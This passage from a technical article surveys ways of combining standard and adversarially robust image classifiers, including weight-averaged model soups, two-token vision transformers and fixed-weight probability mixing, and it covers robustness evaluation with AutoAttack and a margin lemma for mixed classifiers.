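# Mixing standard and adversarially trained classifiers to recover clean accuracy

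## Why adversarial training costs accuracy, and the idea of using two classifiers

A neural network that classifies images can score well on ordinary photographs and still misclassify nearly all of them after small changes to their pixel values, computed to cause errors. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is an adversarial example. Researchers can train networks to resist these perturbations to a useful degree, but the resistant networks make more mistakes on unaltered images. Mixed classifiers and related methods are meant to recover the lost accuracy by combining a resistant network with an ordinary one after both have been trained.

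### Perturbations and the two accuracies

A classifier takes an image $x$, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. When the prediction for $x$ is correct, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image $x+\delta$ that is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, but receives a different prediction.

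The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation allowed under a chosen norm. In the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two benchmarks of small colour images, is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A change this small is hard to see, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) at once.

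Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack that can perturb each image within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed. Certified robustness would remove this uncertainty by proving mathematically that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. But in 2020, Croce and Hein judged provable defences not yet competitive with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

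### Adversarial training and TRADES

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ until the loss $\ell$, a measure of error, is small on average over the training images $x$ and their labels $y$. Adversarial training does the same with images that are already as hard as the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

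The attacker maximizes the loss, and the trainer minimizes that maximum. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) framed the subject this way, borrowing from robust optimization, the mathematics of planning for the worst case. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back inside the budget if it has left. The trainer then updates the network on the resulting image. The extra gradient computations make robust training compute-intensive, but the most robust of the defences that Croce and Hein tested were all variations or fine-tunings of this scheme.

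The formula shows part of the reason clean accuracy falls. The loss depends on the worst point in a ball of possible inputs, and the untouched image is only one point in that ball. A fine texture may be an excellent clue to the class in ordinary photographs, but if changing each pixel by up to eight steps can erase or fake it, a network that relies on it will have a high worst-case loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards coarser clues, which identify the class in fewer images.

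Limited data is another part of the cause, because classifying a whole ball around each image correctly seems to take many more examples than classifying the image alone. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, report that a small robust network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.01% of training images but only 45.55% of test images when both were perturbed with PGD. They add that standard networks benefit enormously from pre-training on larger image collections, while the benefit for robust networks is less well understood and may be smaller. Theorists disagree about whether some loss would remain with unlimited data.

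TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, is a popular variant of adversarial training that makes the balance explicit. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell_{\text{surrogate}}\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the network's output can change from its output on $x$ when the image is perturbed within the budget, without using the true label. The parameter $\beta$ weights the second term. At $\beta=0$ TRADES is standard training, and as $\beta$ grows the network becomes more robust and less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues found the best robustness at $\beta=6$. Because $\beta$ is fixed before training, getting a different balance requires training another network.

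### Measuring robustness without fooling oneself

The raw scores of a network are its logits $z_1,\dots,z_c$, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by ten keeps the predicted class the same but raises its probability to 0.99995.

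That rescaling can make an attack fail even though it removes none of the adversarial examples. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks, and in finite-precision arithmetic it becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move. Hiding useful gradients in this way, by design or by accident, is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy that scored 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the PGD estimate of robust accuracy much more accurate.

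AutoAttack is that more varied set. It runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls; after each halving the search resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from the ratio of differences between logits. Rescaling the logits leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick above does not work against it. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
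- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9% but only 26.93% under AutoAttack.

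RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed procedure that its makers recommend as a minimal test and do not claim to be the ultimate attack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoAttack as reliable for deterministic defences like adversarial training. A defence with unusual parts may withstand AutoAttack without being robust, so it also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence and targets its weak points. AutoAttack marks a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers the accuracy by a further 0.2 points or more after the gradient attacks have finished. One CIFAR-10 defence with that mark scored 71.28%, and Bai and colleagues note that an adaptive attack reduced its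 accuracy to 64.20%.

Combined classifiers need more careful robustness testing than most, because combining models can mask the gradients that attacks use. A hard switch between two models has no useful gradient at the switch. Even averaging the models' probabilities can mask gradients, because attack software generally takes logits as input and applies its own softmax. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a mild case in a combination that passes the robust model's logits through a nonlinear function. When the attack took its gradients through that function, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. When the gradients largely bypassed the function, accuracy fell to 41.80%. This 1.17-point difference is larger than the 0.87 points of robustness that the method as a whole loses.

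### The size of the cost on CIFAR-100

Robust models lose more accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 10,000 test images, than on the easier CIFAR-10. Two models that recur in the literature on mixing illustrate the gap.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier (ResNet-152) | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| Robust classifier (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22% | 42.67% |

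The robust classifier makes 2,478 mistakes on clean images, nearly three times the standard classifier's 862. Under AutoAttack, it still classifies just over 40% of the test set correctly, while the standard classifier gets every image wrong. That robustness is not worth the extra mistakes for a service that is rarely attacked, and Bai and colleagues say the loss of clean accuracy is an important reason practitioners are reluctant to adopt robust models.

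The two models differ in architecture and training data as well as in adversarial training, so the 16-point gap between them does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the standard network on CIFAR-100 from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a far larger collection of photographs. Wang and colleagues trained the robust network using TRADES with $\beta=5$. They added 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the CIFAR-100 training set, but no outside photographs. The gap is better read as the tradeoff a user faces when choosing between two strong models of their time.

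The results with synthetic images also show how much of the gap came from a lack of data. An earlier robust model of the same architecture, trained without synthetic images, reached 60.86% clean and 30.03% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues reached 70.21% and 38.69% with one million synthetic images. With 50 million and a longer training run, they reached the figures in the table. Both accuracies rose together, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from using synthetic images and also aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

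### Two finished classifiers in place of one

The standard classifier, $g$, is more accurate on clean images, and the robust classifier, $h$, is more accurate under attack. Because a system cannot determine for certain whether an image has been attacked, it can't always choose the right model. It can instead combine the two, in the hope that $g$ will correct many of $h$'s mistakes on clean images and $h$ will preserve accuracy under attack. Conventional ensembles for robustness combine several models that all serve the same purpose, whereas this approach uses $g$ for clean accuracy and $h$ for robustness.

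In the simplest versions, the combination uses two existing models and requires no further training. The user can replace either model when a better one appears, whatever its training method, so the combination benefits from large-scale pre-training through $g$ and from progress in robust training through $h$. Bai and colleagues also stress that the user can shift the balance between accuracy and robustness at inference by changing one number, whereas TRADES would require a new training run. However, running two models takes more computation and memory. According to the MixedNUTS paper by Bai and colleagues, running both CIFAR-100 models takes about 108 billion floating-point operations per image, compared with 78 billion for the robust model alone. It also requires keeping nearly twice as many parameters in memory.

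An attacker may be able to fool the combination through the standard classifier $g$, because a standard network under attack usually gives a wrong class a probability close to 1. For example, if $g$ gives 0.99 to a wrong class, while the robust classifier $h$ gives 0.60 to the right class and 0.20 to that wrong one, an equal average gives the wrong class 0.595 and the right class at most 0.305. The combination is then wrong even though $h$ was right. A component that sets the weight of each model may help, but an attacker can also look for perturbations that make it favour $g$. Any claim that a combined classifier is robust therefore has to be tested with attacks on the whole system, including the part that combines the two models.

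The methods differ mainly in where they combine the two classifiers. Many average the two models' output probabilities, giving the robust model a share $\alpha$ that is either the same for every image or set by another network. Others choose one model for each image, for instance by comparing their confidence. One can also average the weights, the learned numbers inside the networks, to get a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Bai and colleagues point out that mixing weights generally requires every network to have the same architecture and initialization. The CIFAR-100 pair, a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16, does not meet that condition, so it can only be combined by mixing outputs or choosing a model for each image.

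## Averaging the weights of standard and robust networks

When two networks have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a user can average the two networks weight by weight. Writing $\theta_{\text{std}}$ for the weights of the standard network and $\theta_{\text{rob}}$ for those of the robust one, the average is

$$\theta_\beta = \beta\,\theta_{\text{rob}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{std}}.$$

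Here $\beta$ is the robust network's share of the average and is unrelated to the TRADES parameter of the same name. The averaged network classifies an image in one forward pass, while mixing outputs takes two. Changing $\beta$ later only requires averaging the weights again. Such an average is called a model soup, a name from a 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues. They fine-tuned one pretrained model several times with different settings and found that averaging the weights of the resulting models produced a more accurate model than any of them.

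Averaging weights can give a different result from averaging predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a small network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ has two hidden units that compute $\max(0,x_1)$ and $\max(0,x_2)$, and its output is the first unit minus the second. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it computes the same function. When the two networks' weights are averaged equally, the output weights $1$ and $-1$ cancel, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input. Averaging their predictions would instead give the original function.

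### Averaging two separately trained networks

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested direct weight averaging on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained two copies of ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, one normally and one adversarially. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 in the maximum norm, the usual value for ImageNet, and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD.

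The standard network had 82.64% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust network had 76.88% and 56.19%. Averaging their weights with a share of 0.1 for the standard network reduced clean accuracy to 28.72% and robust accuracy to 8.56%. An equal average classified 0.14% of clean images correctly, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With a share of 0.1 for the robust network, clean accuracy fell less, to 78.56%, but robust accuracy was only 0.01%.

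The usual way to describe such a failure is as a loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) gives a definition due to Frankle and colleagues, for two networks with about the same loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{\beta\in[0,1]} \mathcal{L}(\theta_\beta) \;-\; \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{std}})+\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{rob}})\big).$$

The loss barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks' weights minus the average loss of the two networks. The accuracy barrier is the average accuracy of the two networks minus the lowest accuracy on the line. For the ViT-B16 pair, the clean accuracy barrier is 79.76 minus 0.10, or nearly 80 points, which is about as large as it can be for networks with this average accuracy.

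Some of this may be due only to the order of the neurons, as in the small example above. *BUMP* cites work by Ainsworth and colleagues that removed the barrier between separately trained networks by permuting the neurons of one to match the other before averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues describe no such step. There is some evidence that alignment also helps with robustness. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020), it greatly reduced the barrier in robust loss between adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks. However, both networks were robust, and the path between them was a curve fitted on PGD examples, not a straight line.

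Between a standard and a robust network there may be a second obstacle, which reordering neurons would not remove. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, connected such a pair on CIFAR-10 with the curve

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_{\text{std}} + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{mid}} + t^2\,\theta_{\text{rob}},$$

and trained the control point $\theta_{\text{mid}}$ to keep the ordinary loss low along the whole curve. This worked, and the clean loss showed no barrier. They then attacked nine networks along the curve with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and found a hill in the robust loss. A similar hill appeared between two adversarially trained networks.

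Zhao and colleagues take the hill as geometric evidence that robustness always involves a trade-off. The experiment fits a narrower explanation equally well, which is that they trained the curve only on clean images, and nothing in that training favours robust networks. They did find robust paths when they trained the curve adversarially, but those paths connected two robust networks or two standard ones, rather than one of each. The experiment does show that a path can preserve clean accuracy throughout and still lose robustness, so a soup with good clean accuracy must also be tested under attack.

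### Sharing all but 768 weights

Rebuffi and colleagues avoided the barrier by training a single network whose standard and robust versions differ very little. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and processes these tokens along with a classification token, an extra vector that is learned in training and is the same for every image. They gave the network two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, and shared all other weights. Each classification token is an adapter, a small set of weights reserved for one kind of input, and contains 768 numbers.

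With $\psi$ for the shared weights, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ for the two tokens, and $w$ for the weight on clean images, the training loss is

$$w\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\big) + (1-w)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\big).$$

They trained from scratch for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), using two PGD steps to perturb the images. Afterwards the user can run the network in clean mode, with the clean token, or in robust mode, with the adversarial one. Since the two modes differ only in their tokens, averaging all their weights amounts to averaging two lists of 768 numbers:

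$$f\big(\,\cdot\,;\psi,\;\beta\phi_{\text{adv}}+(1-\beta)\phi_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

Those few separate weights are essential. A network trained on the same mixture with all weights shared reached 82.37% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. A network with two tokens and equal loss weights reached 83.56% clean accuracy in clean mode and 49.87% robust accuracy in robust mode. Larger adapters, including one with 591,000 extra weights, did about as well. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why such a small change has such a large effect.

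In *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, Wei, Zhao and Li (2023) observe that the filters of standard and robust networks have different weight distributions. They argue that this difference is intrinsic to static networks, which apply the same weights to every input, so such networks can hardly improve clean and robust accuracy at once. The failure of the fully shared network fits that view, but the two-token network shows that almost all the weights can serve both purposes, provided something outside the network selects the mode.

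Setting $w=0.4$ improved both modes: clean accuracy with the clean token rose to 83.76%, and robust accuracy with the adversarial token rose to 52.19%. The next table follows clean accuracy between the two modes of this network and sets it beside the two separately trained networks. (Rebuffi and colleagues count the share from the clean end, so their $\beta$ is one minus the share given here.)

| Robust share $\beta$ | Separate networks, averaged weights | Two-token network, averaged tokens | Two-token network, averaged output probabilities |
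|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.64% | 83.76% | 83.76% |
| 0.1 | 78.56% | 83.69% | 83.73% |
| 0.3 | 1.72% | 83.05% | 83.62% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| 0.7 | 0.21% | 79.74% | 82.15% |
| 0.9 | 28.72% | 78.63% | 79.97% |
| 1 | 76.88% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

With averaged tokens, clean accuracy changes smoothly, with no barrier. The equal average recovers 3.24 of the 5.51 points that separate robust mode from clean mode. The loss in robustness is harder to quantify because Rebuffi and colleagues publish the robust accuracy of intermediate soups only as curves, which also change smoothly.

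They ran a stronger attack, AutoAttack combined with a further gradient attack, on the robust mode and on the purely adversarially trained network. The robust mode scored 49.55% and the purely adversarial network 54.15%, so co-training lowers robustness by 4.6 points before any averaging. Both figures are two to three points lower than under PGD, so the curves for the intermediate soups are probably too high by a similar amount.

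The last column shows the results of running the network twice, once in each mode, and averaging the output probabilities. This keeps more clean accuracy than averaging weights at every intermediate share, but the two methods may differ in robustness at the same share. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore plotted clean against robust accuracy for both methods, and output averaging still gave the better trade-off. The advantage of averaging weights is that it gives nearly as good a trade-off with half the computation.

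They also tried shares slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. A robust share of −0.05 raised clean accuracy from 83.76% to 83.81%, and a share of 1.05 raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.26%. These gains amount to 25 and 35 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is too few to rely on.

### Soups on variants of ImageNet

Images can also differ from the training photographs without a computed perturbation, for example because they are sketches or were taken in bad weather. This is called natural distribution shift. No attacker is searching for the worst case, so classifying these images accurately is not evidence of robustness to attack.

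Rebuffi and colleagues measured average accuracy over the ordinary ImageNet test set and seven variants. The standard network averaged 55.84%, the adversarially trained one 56.09%, and the best output mixture of the two 58.99%. Their best soup, a weight average with a robust share of 0.1, averaged 61.23%. The clean mode alone averaged 61.18%, so averaging the weights added only 0.05 points, and nearly all of the gain comes from training on clean and adversarial images together.

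Accuracy on individual datasets changes much more than the average accuracy does, and in opposite directions. On Conflict Stimuli, images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, accuracy rises from 39.77% in clean mode to 56.48% in robust mode, as one would expect if adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture. On ImageNet-A, natural photographs that standard networks tend to get wrong, it falls from 38.37% to 13.39%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the equal average of the two modes does best, at 55.64%, but it beats them by only about 1.2 and 0.4 points.

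### Fine-tuning from one robust network

Networks can also stay compatible if they are all fine-tuned from the same network. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, used this mainly to combine robustness under different norms, since a network trained against one norm often remains vulnerable under another. Besides the maximum norm $\ell_\infty$, they considered the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels.

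On CIFAR-10 they trained a network against norm $p$ for 200 epochs and fine-tuned a copy against norm $q$ for 10 more. They then averaged the parent $\theta_p$ with its descendant $\theta_{p\to q}$:

$$w\,\theta_p + (1-w)\,\theta_{p\to q}.$$

As $w$ fell from 1 to 0, robustness moved smoothly from one norm to the other. When the norms were similar ($\ell_2$ paired with $\ell_1$ or with $\ell_\infty$), some of the soups in between were more robust than the networks at the ends. For instance, on CIFAR-10, the soup of an $\ell_\infty$ network and its $\ell_2$ descendant was most robust under $\ell_\infty$ at $w=0.9$, slightly more so than the $\ell_\infty$ network alone ($w=1$).

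The advantage disappears when the norms are less similar. Networks trained against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks beat every soup for that pair. When an image counted as correct only if it survived attacks under all three norms, the best CIFAR-10 soup scored 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a network always trained on the most damaging of the three attacks.

A standard and a robust network have less in common than two robust ones, so the soups of robust networks that beat their endpoints are weak evidence about recovering clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested a standard-robust soup on ImageNet by averaging an $\ell_\infty$-robust ViT-B16 with a copy fine-tuned on clean images for at most three epochs. Clean and robust accuracy traded off smoothly along the line between the two networks, again in a plot without printed values, and they claim no gain over the endpoints for this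 pair. The parent has to be the robust network because, they note, a short adversarial fine-tuning works poorly from a standard one.

Their default attack was 40 steps of Auto-PGD, one of the four components of AutoAttack. Relying on this one component is less of a weakness for soups than for other combinations of models. A soup is a single deterministic network, with no switch or extra function between the attacker and the gradients, so combining the models adds no obvious new source of gradient masking, and AutoAttack can be run on the soup without modification.

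Croce and colleagues also used soups to adapt to natural shift, combining three robust networks with one fine-tuned on clean images. They tried 460 combinations of weights and picked the best using about 1,000 labelled images from each dataset. Choosing a separate soup for each dataset gave an average accuracy of 64.24%, against 59.46% for the best single soup. Most of the difference came from Conflict Stimuli, where accuracy rose from 38.52% to 67.03% and the standard network had a weight of −0.4 in the best soups. The average gain on the other seven datasets was about 1.4 points.

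### Earlier work on natural distribution shift

Weight averaging was first used for robustness to natural shifts in the data. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on one dataset raises accuracy there but often lowers it on other kinds of images. WiSE-FT (Wortsman et al., 2022) interpolates between the weights before and after fine-tuning to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) reports such a loss: a pretrained model averaged 47.24% on three shifted variants of ImageNet, and two fine-tuned versions averaged about 41.3%. A plain soup, which simply averages model weights, scored 25.95% on ImageNet-A, barely above the better fine-tuned model's 25.03%. Searching for better weights with ImageNet-A validation images raised this to 35.71% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself.

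Task arithmetic, due to Ilharco and colleagues, generalises interpolation. As *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) sets it out, a task vector is the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights, $\tau_t=\theta_{\text{ft}}^{t}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and a user adds scaled task vectors to the pretrained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_t \lambda_t\tau_t.$$

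If a standard and a robust network both start from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, their soup is the special case with coefficients $1-\beta$ and $\beta$. The common start matters because, according to *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026), networks with a shared initialisation often stay in a compatible basin, a region of weights where the loss remains low.

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, applied the same idea to image corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. They trained a standard network and a corruption-resistant one from the same starting weights, and took the direction in which each network's weights had moved. From the resistant network's direction they subtracted its projection onto the standard one. The remainder is the robust weight signature, which they added to the standard network when the corruption occurred. This produced useful signatures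 when both networks started from the same trained network, but not when they started from the same random weights.

For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100, signatures limited to the first five layers raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 36.76% to 58.78%. Clean accuracy stayed at 71.44%, whereas training on all 19 corruptions at once reduced it to 67.34%. It stayed the same only because the test removed the signature for clean images and applied the right one for each corruption. Cai and colleagues call this a perfect oracle and suggest that environment sensors could approximate it. A fog sensor is plausible, but an adversarial change too small to see would be much harder for a sensor to detect. They also excluded adversarial attacks and adversarial training from the study, so their results are not evidence that signatures protect against attacks.

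### Vision-language encoders and the training that soups require

CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, seems well suited to weight averaging because many adversarially fine-tuned versions descend from the same pretrained encoder. Direct tests of averaging standard and robust CLIP weights under full AutoAttack appear to be scarce. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes weight interpolation as a baseline and reports that its own fine-tuning method achieves higher clean and robust accuracy, averaged over 16 datasets. Its AutoAttack results use a perturbation budget of only 1/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines two experts that start from one CLIP encoder, but both are adversarially trained on PGD examples, so neither is a standard network.

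The standard–robust soups that worked under attack all needed special training first. The two-token network of Rebuffi and colleagues has to be trained from scratch on clean and adversarial images together, so the method cannot be applied to two finished classifiers. The method of Croce and colleagues needs a finished robust network and further fine-tuning, which can be as short as one epoch. For their experiments on natural shift, however, they fine-tuned the standard member for 100 epochs, a third of a full training run, to gain slightly more clean accuracy.

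FLOAT, the method of *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022), also requires special training, but it can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness without averaging two networks. It trains one set of weights, using them unchanged for clean images and adding scaled noise to them for adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each type of image. At inference, reducing the noise raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness.

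All three methods let the user change the balance after training, but none lets them swap in a better standard classifier that someone else has trained, because the standard side has to come from the same training process as the robust side.

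## Averaging output probabilities with a fixed weight

Averaging the outputs of two finished classifiers avoids the restrictions of weight averaging, because the two networks only need to choose among the same classes. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, gave this method its basic form. Let $G_i(x)$ and $H_i(x)$ be the probabilities that the standard classifier $g$ and the robust classifier $h$ give to class $i$, that is, the softmax of their logits. The logit of the mixed classifier for class $i$ is then

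$$h^{\alpha}_i(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha)\,G_i(x) + \alpha\,H_i(x)\big).$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is the robust classifier's share of the average and is the same for every image. The mixture makes the same predictions as $g$ at $\alpha=0$ and as $h$ at $\alpha=1$. The logarithm turns the averaged probabilities back into logits, the form that attack software takes as input, and does not change which class ranks first.

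### Origins in locally biased smoothing

The formula came out of work on certified robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for randomised smoothing, a technique that can turn any classifier into a certifiably robust one. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often. With Gaussian noise, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length changes the result.

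Anderson and Sojoudi objected in 2022 that noise with an average of zero is often the wrong kind. It leaves a linear classifier exactly as it was, for example, so it can't make one more robust. They showed that, to a first approximation, the best noise moves the input towards its true class. For a two-class problem in which the sign of $g(x)$ gives the prediction, their method, called locally biased smoothing, replaces $g(x)$ with

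$$g(x) + \gamma\, o(x)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_{*}.$$

When the input moves a distance $\gamma$, $g$ can change by roughly $\gamma\|\nabla g(x)\|_{*}$ at most, where $\|\cdot\|_{*}$ is the dual of the norm used to measure distance. The true class is unknown at inference, so an oracle $o(x)$, equal to $1$ or $-1$, supplies a guess, and $\gamma$ sets how much to trust that guess.

Their oracle was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the class of the most similar training image. Such classifiers are fairly robust but not accurate enough for harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 they classify about 35% of clean images correctly, while an adversarially trained network can reach 50% even under attack. Bai and colleagues therefore used a robust neural network as the oracle and extended the formula to many classes:

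$$(1-w_i)\,g_i(x) + w_i\,h_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{\gamma R_i(x)}{1+\gamma R_i(x)}.$$

Here $R_i(x)$ represents distrust of $g$ at the image $x$. The older method would set it to the size of $g$'s gradient, on the theory that a steep function is easy to attack. Bai and colleagues compared three gradient-based choices with the constant $1$, and the constant gave the best trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy. In the longer journal version, they suggest that this is because the gradient describes $g$ at only one point, and an attacker can look for a nearby point where the gradient is small and $g$ is wrong. With $R_i=1$, the weight $w_i$ equals $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ for every image and class. This constant is the mixing weight $\alpha$.

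### Probabilities and logits

In the same experiments, averaging probabilities did better than averaging logits because it limits the damage $g$ can do when an attacker controls it. A probability is never above 1, so $g$ can add at most $1-\alpha$ to the score of a wrong class, whereas a logit has no upper limit.

Suppose there are ten classes and $\alpha=0.9$. Under attack, $g$ gives one wrong class a logit 50 higher than the right class, while $h$ still gives the right class a logit 4 higher than all others. If we average the logits, the wrong class beats the right one by $0.1\times 50 - 0.9\times 4 = 1.4$, so the mixture is wrong even though $h$ has 90% of the weight. If we average the probabilities instead, the right class gets about 0.77 and the wrong one 0.11. No attack on $g$ could reverse this result, because $g$ already gives the wrong class a probability of almost 1.

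### The margin lemma

The bound on $g$'s contribution leads to a guarantee. It needs a slightly stronger notion of certified robustness than usual: $h$ is certifiably robust at $x$ with margin $\mu$ and radius $r$ if, for its predicted class $y$, every other class $i$ and every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_p\le r$,

$$H_y(x+\delta) \;\ge\; H_i(x+\delta) + \mu.$$

So $h$ must keep its prediction throughout the ball, and keep it with room to spare. The lemma of Bai and colleagues gives the margin that is enough to protect the mixture:

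Let $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$. If $h$ predicts class $y$ with a margin of at least $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ over every other class throughout the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, the mixture also predicts $y$ everywhere in that ball.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any perturbation within the radius and any class $i$ other than $y$. In the mixture, the probability of $y$ exceeds that of $i$ by

$$(1-\alpha)\big[G_y(x+\delta)-G_i(x+\delta)\big] + \alpha\big[H_y(x+\delta)-H_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

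Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the first bracket is at least $-1$, whatever the attacker does to $g$. By assumption, the second bracket is at least $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. The sum is therefore at least

$$-(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = 0,$$

and no class can overtake $y$. The condition $\alpha\ge\frac12$ is there because a smaller $\alpha$ would require a margin above 1, which no classifier can have.

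The required margin falls from 1 at $\alpha=0.5$ to 0.667 at 0.6, 0.429 at 0.7, 0.25 at 0.8 and 0.111 at 0.9. The lemma is also tight, meaning that no smaller margin is enough without an assumption about $g$. If $h$'s lead over some class falls short of the required margin anywhere in the ball, a standard classifier that gives that class a probability of 1 at that point will change the mixture's prediction.

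### Two images at $\alpha = 0.6$

For example, suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that $g$ gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and "cat" almost nothing. The robust classifier still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10, a margin of 0.75, which is above the required 0.667. The mixture gives "cat" $0.6\times0.85=0.51$ and "dog" $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.99=0.456$, so it classifies the image correctly.

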